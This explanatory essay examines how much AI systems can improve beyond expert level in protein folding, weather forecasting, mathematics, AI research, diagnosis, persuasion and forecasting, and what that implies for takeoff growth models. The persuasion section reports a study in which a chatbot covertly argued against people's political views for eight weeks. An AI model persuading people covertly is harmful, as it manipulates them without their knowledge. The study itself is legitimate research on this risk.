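Reducing the prediction error from 4 Å to 2 Å adds 22 points, while eliminating the last 0.25 Å adds about one. But the ceiling depends heavily on the assumed experimental error. If that error is 0.6 Å, a perfect prediction would score 99, so scores in the low 90s would leave room for improvement.

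Kryshtafovych and colleagues believe that most single-chain predictions have reached the experimental limit. Their evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Between 2022 and 2024, poor predictions became rarer but the best scores hardly changed, even though DeepMind released a new model, AlphaFold 3. The organisers found the same pattern in root-mean-square distances, which have no cutoff, so the plateau is probably not just an effect of GDT_TS counting every error below 1 Å as perfect.

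No person can work out a protein's shape unaided, so "superhuman" needs a different meaning here, such as software doing better alone than with human help. For much of CASP's history, groups that combined software with human judgement beat fully automatic servers, but in CASP16 a server had the best single-chain results of any group.

A stricter standard is for a prediction to be more accurate than an experiment. In the example above, two independent experiments would differ by about 1.3 Å, so one would score about 83 against the other. A prediction that scored 90 against the first experiment would therefore be closer to the truth than the second experiment. This reasoning fails if the prediction shares the first experiment's errors, which is possible because AlphaFold learned from experimental structures.

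Checking structures against the raw data is a better test. In CASP16, an assessor compared predicted and experimental structures with the original electron-microscope maps and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures.

### What happened after AlphaFold 2

Predictions at CASP15, in 2022, improved only slightly for single chains but hugely for complexes, in which several chains bind together. They improved little further for either at CASP16. The table summarises the CASP16 results that Kryshtafovych and colleagues report.

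| Task | Result in CASP16 | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Single protein chains | Median best GDT_TS above 90 | Little for most targets |
| Protein complexes | Median best contact score about 0.8 out of 1 | Probably some |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight targets | A lot |
| RNA | Nearly all predictions poor unless a related structure was known | A lot |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3's median error just over 1 Å, with many large misses | A lot for unfamiliar molecules |
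| Proteins and other molecules that change shape | Five partial successes on ten targets | A lot |

Even single-chain prediction isn't completely solved. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that at least one group got the overall fold right for every target, but irregular regions and shape changes caused by neighbouring chains were still difficult to predict. Larger proteins were also harder. Of the 21 single-chain targets (or parts of targets) with a best score below 90, 18 came from proteins with 500 or more amino acids.

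AlphaFold 2 has difficulty predicting how antibodies bind to their targets because it relies on evolutionary evidence. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other across related species, which helps the program work out which parts are close together. An antibody and the virus it attacks have no such shared history. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two ways around this problem: generating very many candidate structures, and using AlphaFold 3's design, which depends less on evolutionary evidence.

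To design drugs, chemists need to know how tightly a molecule binds as well as where. CASP16's best predictions of binding strength had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.42 with experiment, so they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving participants the experimental structures didn't help, so better structure prediction alone probably wouldn't solve this.

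CASP (2026) described the 2024 results as suggesting a "performance plateau" and designed CASP17 around the weak areas. It asked for more antibody complexes, RNA and difficult proteins, among other targets. Because the targets will be harder, average scores will be difficult to compare with those from earlier rounds.

The first CASP17 results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories, including single chains and antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer and selects among their answers. The information comes from the supercomputer center itself and includes rankings but no accuracy scores, so it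 doesn't show whether CASP17 ended the plateau.

### Drawing thousands of samples

AlphaFold can produce different structures for the same protein if the user changes its random seed or other settings. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a good structure, 50 attempts would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one. 8,000 attempts would almost certainly produce several, but someone would still have to pick out the good ones, about eight on average.

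In CASP16, a group called MassiveFold generated about 8,040 structures for each of many targets and gave them to all participants. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the shared structures generally didn't improve the best predictions, though they helped some weaker groups.

On 24 single-chain targets where the samples varied widely in quality, choosing by AlphaFold 2's own confidence estimates typically gave a structure within 0.02 of the best available on a scale from 0 to 1, so selection was not the main difficulty. For the places where chains meet in a complex, choosing by a simple consensus method typically gave a result about 0.1 below the best available on a similar scale, and the best individual method did slightly worse. Better selection could therefore increase the returns to sampling for complexes.

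Sampling has helped most with antibodies. One group used it to get the best antibody results in CASP15, and another did well in CASP16 by combining it with an older physics-based method for fitting molecules together. The second group had only partial success, and nobody knows how much of that success came from the extra samples.

Selection is also a weakness of general-purpose AI agents. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents on protein structure prediction. They did reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, but much worse when they couldn't. They were barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts.

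### Do larger protein models help?

Studies of protein language models provide evidence about training compute. These models learn by predicting missing or following amino acids in protein sequences, much as chatbots learn from text. A common measure of their error is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Lower is better, and guessing at random among the 20 standard amino acids gives a perplexity of 20.

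Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found diminishing returns as models grew, and a plateau in training loss. Their 35-million-parameter model reached a perplexity comparable to that of models with 15 billion and 100 billion parameters.

*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic. It cites several studies in which loss closely followed a power law, and argues that existing models need more training. A power law allows for diminishing returns but not a true plateau, unless the removable part of the loss has nearly run out. That could happen with proteins because evolution is partly random. If several amino acids would work equally well at some position, no model can reliably predict which one a particular species has.

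Lower perplexity is also useful only if it helps with biological tasks. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) trained models on yearly versions of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024 and tested how well they predicted protein function. Performance improved overall, with no sign of saturation, but some years' additional data made it worse. This suggests that the new sequences still contained useful information, even if larger models had stopped gaining much from the old ones.

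For most single chains, the measure probably limits the scores. For RNA, the limit is more likely to be a lack of data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that the main public database added only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, although they accept that RNA may also be a harder problem. Data on drug-like molecules may soon become more plentiful, since a British project called OpenBind aims to produce 500,000 experimental structures of them bound to proteins within five years. If an unchanged method became much more accurate after training on these structures with a similar amount of compute, that would be good evidence that a lack of data had been the limit.

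### Hurricane forecasts improve by a day

Weather forecasters can express progress in days. If a new model's three-day forecast is as accurate as an old model's two-day forecast, the new model has gained a day. Unlike a percentage score, this measure doesn't shrink as errors approach zero.

A reduction in forecast error can be expressed as a gain in days. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, the 2023 paper on Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather, compares forecasts of 88 tropical cyclones. A leading European physics model misplaced the storm's centre by an average of 162 km after three days and 272 km after five, so its error grew by about 29% a day. Pangu-Weather's average errors were 120 km and 196 km. Given that 29% daily growth, Pangu-Weather's five-day forecast was as accurate as the physics model's forecast at 3.7 days, a gain of about 1.3 days.

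In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on a cyclone forecasting model that also predicts storm strength and wind structure. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The company says a gain of this size would have taken about a decade at the past 20 years' rate of progress.

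The Pangu-Weather figures suggest that by 2023 AI could already predict storm tracks about a day further ahead than a physics model could with the same accuracy, though on different storms. Predicting storm strength equally well in the same global model is a more surprising advance, because forecasters had thought this required very detailed simulations of the storm's core.

The new model's input has a resolution of 28 km, which Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than that of traditional models. Even a smaller version at 111 km performs well, and nobody fully understands why. In a physics model, halving the horizontal grid spacing takes about eight times the compute, because the model has four times as many columns of air and each time step has to be half as long. The AI result suggests that physics models need much of this compute because of their method, not because accurate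 forecasts of a storm's strength inherently require it.

Google DeepMind also uses extra compute to generate more scenarios for each storm, 1,000 this year compared with 50 last year. This should hardly improve the average forecast. If the scenarios are realistic and independent, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of scenarios, so the increase reduces it by only about 2%. The benefit is in estimating rare dangers. An outcome with a 1% chance would be missing from a set of 50 scenarios about 60% of the time, but would appear about ten times in a set of 1,000. Forecasters use the proportion of scenarios in which an outcome occurs as its probability, so unlike protein modellers, they don't need to pick the one correct scenario.

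Weather forecasting also has a human-expert baseline in the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's storm tracks had been more accurate than the official ones in 2026 up to early September, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The official forecasters had access to the AI model's predictions, so this baseline is stricter than unaided human performance. It applies only to measurable features such as a storm's position. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Human specialists decide which models to trust, using live aircraft and satellite data on the storm.

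Better data can still improve AI forecasts. Most AI weather models learn from an "analysis", an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a physics model. Any errors in the analysis carry over into the forecasts, and testing against the same analysis may not reveal them. AlphaFold may similarly share the errors of experimental structures. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* adds satellite and weather-station observations, and it predicts rain, temperature and humidity more accurately than other global models when tested against such observations.

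### How far ahead can anyone predict the weather?

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every T days, then

useful range = T × log2(largest tolerable error / starting error)

If forecast errors double every T days, each halving of the starting error extends the forecast range by T days, and the range has no absolute limit. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so each further halving adds less time. If the first halving adds two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, even unlimited precision can't add more than four days.

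Forecasters have long put the limit at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, review more recent estimates, which are somewhat longer:

- Making today's starting errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics and polar regions to about 15 days.
- In simulations that assume a perfect model, errors level off after 17 days in the same regions and after more than 20 days in the tropics.
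- Averaging many forecasts, which removes some of the random error, extends the limit to about 23 days.

Useful weather forecasts outside the tropics now extend about ten days ahead. If the limit is 15 days, forecasts would take about 50 years to reach it at the traditional pace of one extra day per decade. These estimates are for large weather patterns, so they don't apply directly to hurricane tracks.

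Vonich and Hakim think the limit could be much further away. They ran GraphCast, an earlier AI model from Google DeepMind, on weather from 2020. They compared each forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments, which were about as large as the normal uncertainty in such data, reduced the squared error at ten days by an average of 86% across 732 forecasts. In a longer experiment with 61 starting dates, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days and were still measurably better than the unadjusted forecasts at 33 days.

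The method uses the outcome to find the starting conditions, so these were not real forecasts. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but they agree that the adjustments partly correct for GraphCast's faults.

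A further objection is that AI models may leave out the process that creates the limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent AI weather models failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. GraphCast has the same problem. A model without this process could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, where small errors do grow quickly. If small-scale errors inevitably ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting conditions should have worked for a month. They also argue that the method can't fit just any outcome, because there were only 1.6% as many adjustable starting values as values to match. This is a reasonable argument that large weather patterns are predictable beyond two weeks, but the weak results in Pangu-Weather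 make predictability at 30 days much less certain. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions before the weather has happened.

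## General-purpose models beyond expert level

Chess engines, AlphaFold and weather models each do one kind of work. General-purpose language models have now surpassed the best people at several kinds of work, including parts of mathematics and AI research where scores have no fixed maximum.

### Unsolved problems as tests

In 1769, Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found a counterexample by computer:

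27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

No one had disproved the conjecture in almost 200 years, but anyone with a calculator can check the counterexample in a minute. Examiners don't need to know the answer in advance, so they can use problems like this to test a system that is more expert than they are.

Most proofs are much harder to check than this sum, but mathematicians can write them in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of the prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the announcement took four pages and the formal proof 17 million lines of Lean. People can't read that much code, but they only need to confirm that it states the right theorem.

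The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero inside a certain strip of width 1 only at points on the strip's centre line. Until this autumn, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at each edge. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof that there are none within one eighth of either edge, which covers a quarter of the strip. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the theorem takes only nine lines to state in Lean. Alpöge's proof settled the rest of the strip just over six weeks later.

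A problem can also stay unsolved because few people have tried it. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier and the list was out of date. Solving an obscure problem is therefore weaker evidence of superhuman ability than proving the Riemann hypothesis would be, which generations of specialists have attempted.

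### A third of the best-known problems in six months

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, to measure progress on problems that many people care about. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous single-year record was four.

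An older AI Impacts study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, about one problem in 300 would be resolved in six months. Resolving 32 out of 100 in that time corresponds to a half-life of about 11 months. The two lists contain different problems, and AI Impacts warns that its estimate probably has several biases, but these differences and biases could hardly account for a hundredfold gap.

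The count can't keep growing at this pace, because only 68 problems are left on the list, and they are likely to be harder on average than the ones already solved. When Bloom started his website, he hoped that clearing away the easier Erdős problems would leave a core that marks the limits of mathematical knowledge. A falling rate of solutions on a fixed list could therefore mean that the remaining problems are harder, even if the models are still improving.

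Models do more than search for counterexamples, which are often the easiest results to check. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, according to djbinder.

Counting papers would be a poor substitute for counting solved problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions of new mathematics papers have doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that their value is hard to quantify. It also calls the rate at which problems on existing lists are solved a crude metric. The paper appeared in August, before most of the best-known results.

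### 372 results from about 4,000 attempts

A list of solved problems is much more informative when the developer also reveals how many attempts failed. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten long-standing problems. It put the total token cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, although Willison (2026) understood this as the cost per problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%.

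In its October release, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Almost every result came from one AI agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The table applies Leech and colleagues' percentages, and its last two rows overlap with the ones above them.

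| Outcome | Problems | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Solution or substantial progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |
| Counterexample | 78 | 2.0% |

By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

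The success rate depends on who chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues compare it with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model is worse. The 372 problems on which the model made progress include 90 from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance using language models' comparisons of pairs. The model therefore made progress on at least 18% of the problems it tried from that list, about twice its overall rate, so important problems weren't necessarily the hardest for it. The list's makers warn that it isn't an expert consensus.

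Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was nearly 11 times higher, or about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still low compared with months of a mathematician's salary.

Solved problems also vary in value. One of the October results is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, which signal-processing software uses constantly. It needs slightly fewer steps than the classic method as the input grows. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes the improvement as a change in an exponent from 1 to 0.9999999999999. Ignoring other differences between the algorithms, that would save less than a trillionth of the work on a billion numbers. Aaronson expects no practical use for it soon, but is confident that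 mathematicians who understood the ideas in all these papers could do many new things with them.

To deal with this, Epoch AI asks mathematicians to sort the problems in its own benchmark of unsolved problems into tiers of significance (*About FrontierMath*). For some problems it also has software that can check a proposed solution. It is still difficult to decide who gets the credit. Epoch AI used to count a problem as solved by AI only if the model had worked entirely alone, but changed the rule in September after people solved several problems by actively directing AI models.

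### Choosing experiments with half the computing

In AI research, experts and models can compete for the best result on an open-ended task. *TasteVal*, the test of how well models choose experiments, sets eight such tasks, including selecting training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so that differences in programming ability don't affect the comparison.

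The 24 human experts worked through the same coding model. Each attempt, human or AI, had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within a total of 120 hours. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing hours the best expert needs / computing hours the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, has a multiplier of 0.03. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before then.

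This ratio remains informative after models surpass the best human because the time a model needs to match the expert's final score can keep falling, from 20 hours to ten and then to five. It works like time odds in chess, where the stronger player gets less time. But comparing models only with people would still miss some progress, because the ratio doesn't count any improvement a model makes in a run after matching that score.

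*TasteVal* therefore compares recent models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converts the result into human units. If a new model were three times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.1 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier would be 3.3. As with KataGo network ratings, errors can build up along the chain. The method also needs tasks that allow much better results, and the designers chose tasks whose best achievable scores are far beyond what experts reach.

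The benchmark's second measure compares final scores without counting speed, on a scale where a weak starting solution is 0 and the best expert is 1. Models' scores on this measure have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

Diminishing returns could explain why only the first measure accelerated. Suppose a researcher's score rises with the fifth root of computing time. A rival whose scores are always 15% higher would reach any given score in half the time, and one whose scores are twice as high would need only 1/32 of the time. The recent trends fit this fairly well, since the multiplier grows about 29-fold in the 14.6 months it takes final scores to double. In earlier years both measures doubled about every 14 months, so one such curve can't describe the whole period. Perhaps the older models' scores were still low enough that extra experiments improved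 them quickly.

If so, models above expert level are getting somewhat better results, which people would need far more computing to match. This is valuable to a laboratory whose computing budget limits its research, but "2.3 times the expert" doesn't mean the discoveries are 2.3 times as good.

The size of Opus 5.5's lead is uncertain because the multipliers vary by orders of magnitude between tasks. Its cost advantage is much larger. An average Opus 5.5 run costs $282, including computing, while an expert's costs $9,123, about 32 times as much.

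Real research is also messier than these tasks, which come with a quick and reliable way to score each attempt. In a variant of four tasks, *TasteVal* withheld this score and told the model only that a hidden measure existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had the scores.

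Models are still worse than the strongest experts at judging whether an improvement is real. In the best human runs, the experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### New combinations of known ideas

*TasteVal* also checked the originality of 540 of the models' solutions by having a language model with web access compare them with the published literature. Better runs more often combined or modified published methods instead of just tuning one, but no solution contained a component new to the literature. The human solutions contained no new components either. Of these, 20% tuned a published method, 72% combined several, and 8% modified one. The experts' advantage over older models therefore can't have come from inventing new components.

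Combining known ideas seems to achieve a lot in mathematics too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another field. Sauer had used it in unexpected places a few times, and OpenAI's model used it to solve two very different problems, in solutions he calls "deeply creative". Another contributor, Tim Santens, had thought of the zeta function result proved in October as "complete science fiction". According to Leech and colleagues, the proof describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

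A model that knows the methods of every field can try far more combinations of them than any specialist. That gives it a lot of room to surpass experts, but nobody knows how much, or whether progress will slow when the remaining problems need ideas that aren't in the literature.

### More thinking for the same model

These results show there was room for improvement above expert level, but they don't provide a rate of return to compute because training compute, reasoning time and methods all changed together.

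One test in *TasteVal* comes closer. It ran Opus 5.0 on six of the tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, plus a fourth setting that made the model keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Efficiency rose with the number of tokens. In the fourth setting, the model was 1.38 times as efficient as at the normal maximum and cost 53% more.

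The confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The model also worked differently at the fourth setting, often writing down numerical predictions before an experiment and listing conditions for stopping it early. These habits may have helped as much as the extra computation, although the extra thinking time probably encouraged them.

OpenAI could run a similar experiment in mathematics by giving the same model ten times the compute on the roughly 3,600 problems where it made no substantial progress. The October release can't replace that experiment because it includes no success rates at different compute budgets. The zeta-function proof didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours of computing, but one success with an unknown amount of compute isn't enough to estimate a return.

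### Proposals and diagnoses

In other tests of expert work, people's choices or a fixed list of answers limit the score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and counted an answer as correct if it matched experienced researchers' preference. Claude Fable 5 was right on 60% of the 92 pairs, while human agreement was an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the model was clearly below the human level but not clearly better than guessing.

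*IdeaTaste*, by Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), had six models write research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people in broad direction but were far behind in their specific approaches. An excellent idea that nobody pursued that year would count against a model on this test. Both results are evidence that models choose research directions differently from people, but neither test could show that a model's choices were better than the researchers' own.

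Medicine is a useful contrast because the models have a large lead on a bounded scale. In a study published in *Science* in October, Microsoft's AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI (2026) gives the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
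| Very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% | 8.7 |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 4.5 |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases. They were generalists, so the study doesn't compare the system with the best specialist for each disease.

MAI-DxO led by 47 points on the hard cases, but no successor can beat it by more than 17. A successor that doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis would raise the score only to about 91%, and some of the remaining points may be out of reach because the information in a case isn't enough to determine the diagnosis. Researchers could avoid this ceiling by comparing how much two systems spend on tests to reach the same accuracy, which would give an efficiency ratio like the one in *TasteVal*.

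### Are people already near the limit in persuasion?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are few real-world mental tasks where AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many others, they think, most of the remaining error is irreducible and people are already near the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

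*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence against the idea that skilled persuaders are near a limit, because there would have been no room for so large an improvement if the canvassers had been close to the best possible performance.

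The prediction about self-interest is narrower, and the donations don't clearly refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier experiment in which participants could donate a small bonus to charity. They objected that people often donate voluntarily, so persuading them to give money doesn't show that AI could persuade them to do something harmful to themselves. The objection is fair, but it makes their prediction hard to test, because researchers can't ethically ask people to do themselves serious harm.

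How a model tries to persuade people can matter more than its skill. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. A flat result from covert persuasion would therefore be weak evidence about the limit for open argument.

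### Are people already near the limit in forecasting?

Forecasting is harder to judge because nobody knows the best possible score. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, then

expected Brier score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

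Even a perfect forecaster can't reduce the first part. If an event's true chance is 70%, their expected score is 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, so a ten-point error barely changes the total. Here "true chance" means the best estimate anyone could make from the available information, so better information can lower the minimum expected score.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model on its ForecastBench test, where lower is better. Extending the trend in a straight line put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The comparison is over a year old, so it can't show who is ahead now.

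Even if models matched superforecasters, that wouldn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because both could be at a limit that neither can pass. We can't tell from the superforecasters' score of 0.081 how close they were to that limit. Their forecasts were perfect if all of that error was irreducible, but if only half was, they typically missed the true chances by about 20 percentage points, and a more accurate forecaster could score much better.

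For AI experiments, researchers can estimate the irreducible part of prediction error directly. *TasteVal* asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, then repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds to measure how much the results varied by chance. Predicting that each experiment would repeat the previous score gave an error of 0.608, of which chance variation accounted for at least 0.211. The best models had closed about half the gap between those two figures, so they still had plenty of room to improve. Researchers can't rerun an election, so the strongest evidence against the near-limit claim would be a system that beat teams of superforecasters by a wide margin on many new questions.

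## What returns above expert level do to takeoff forecasts

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do the research that improves them. Forecasters describe a takeoff by its speed and extent. Both depend on how much more research gets done when AI systems that already match the best human researchers improve further. If improvement beyond that level adds little, progress can slow down even though AI does all the research.

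### A growth model with smarter researchers

Many forecasts start from an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, meaning how much performance developers get out of fixed hardware, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work: if λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements are to find once the easy ones are gone. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

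growth rate = R^λ / A^β

While people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies hire. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

Better software can also make each AI researcher smarter. Let R be proportional to A^(1+q), where q is the return to quality above expert level. If q is 0.4, a tenfold improvement in software raises research effort 25-fold, with a factor of 10 from numbers and 2.5 from quality. The condition for acceleration becomes

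λ × (1 + q) > β

For example, suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6. If q = 0, the left side is 0.5 and growth slows. If q = 0.4, the left side is 0.7 and growth accelerates. The threshold between the two is q = 0.2. The table shows how many months each tenfold improvement in software takes, assuming the first takes a year in every case. In the last column, q is 0.4 until software is 100 times better, and zero after that.

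| Tenfold improvement | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.4, then 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 15.1 | 12 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Third | 19.0 | 12 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | 23.9 | 12 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Fifth | 30.1 | 12 | 4.8 | 15.1 |
| Sixth | 37.9 | 12 | 3.8 | 19.0 |
| **All six** | 11.5 years | 6 years | 3.6 years | 6.4 years |

Raising q from 0 to 0.4 makes the whole process about three times as fast. The last two columns are identical for almost two years, so an observer couldn't tell from the early acceleration alone whether higher quality was about to stop helping. With q = 0.4, the equation makes software infinitely good in just under five years, so it must fail before then.

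The other two exponents matter just as much. If β were 0.4, growth would accelerate even with q = 0, and if it were 0.8, q = 0.4 wouldn't be enough.

### Research returns in chess software

If research effort keeps doubling at a steady rate, software eventually doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. A ratio above 1 is enough for acceleration, even if researchers don't get smarter.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then at Epoch AI, estimated this ratio for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For Stockfish they got about 0.8, close to the 0.83 in the worked case. If AI research were like chess programming, a software-only takeoff would therefore slow down unless q were at least about 0.2.

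This return to research, unlike a return to compute, measures how much more efficient the engine gets when its developers put in more work. If ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, as in the long-run chess data, and the research ratio is 0.8, then ten times the research effort would make the software about 6.3 times as efficient, which would add 194 points. The gain from hardware doesn't determine the research ratio, which could be 0.8 or 3 even in a game where faster hardware added only 50 points.

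The chess estimate also depends on how much time the engines have. In the Stockfish tests described earlier, three years of software improvements had the same effect as about 6 times more computing time in short games and about 16 times more in longer ones. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in longer games is about 1.5 times as large for the same research effort. A ratio of 0.8 measured in short games would therefore become about 1.2 in longer ones, which is above the dividing line.

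Forecasters can't estimate q, the return to quality, from chess. Stockfish can't write the next version of itself, so its improvements don't make its developers smarter.

### Forethought's software intelligence explosion

Forethought, a research institute, published two papers in 2025 on whether better software alone could drive a takeoff. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from the Epoch AI researchers' estimate for computer vision, a ratio of about 1.4. They adjusted it upwards because better algorithms make AI systems smarter as well as more efficient to run, and downwards because research also needs computing power for experiments.

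In the second paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the adjusted ratio, with a median of 1.2. In the growth model above, the adjusted ratio is λ(1+q)/β, which is 1.17 when q is 0.4. Their median is almost the same as the accelerating case in the table, but their range extends well below and well above 1. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

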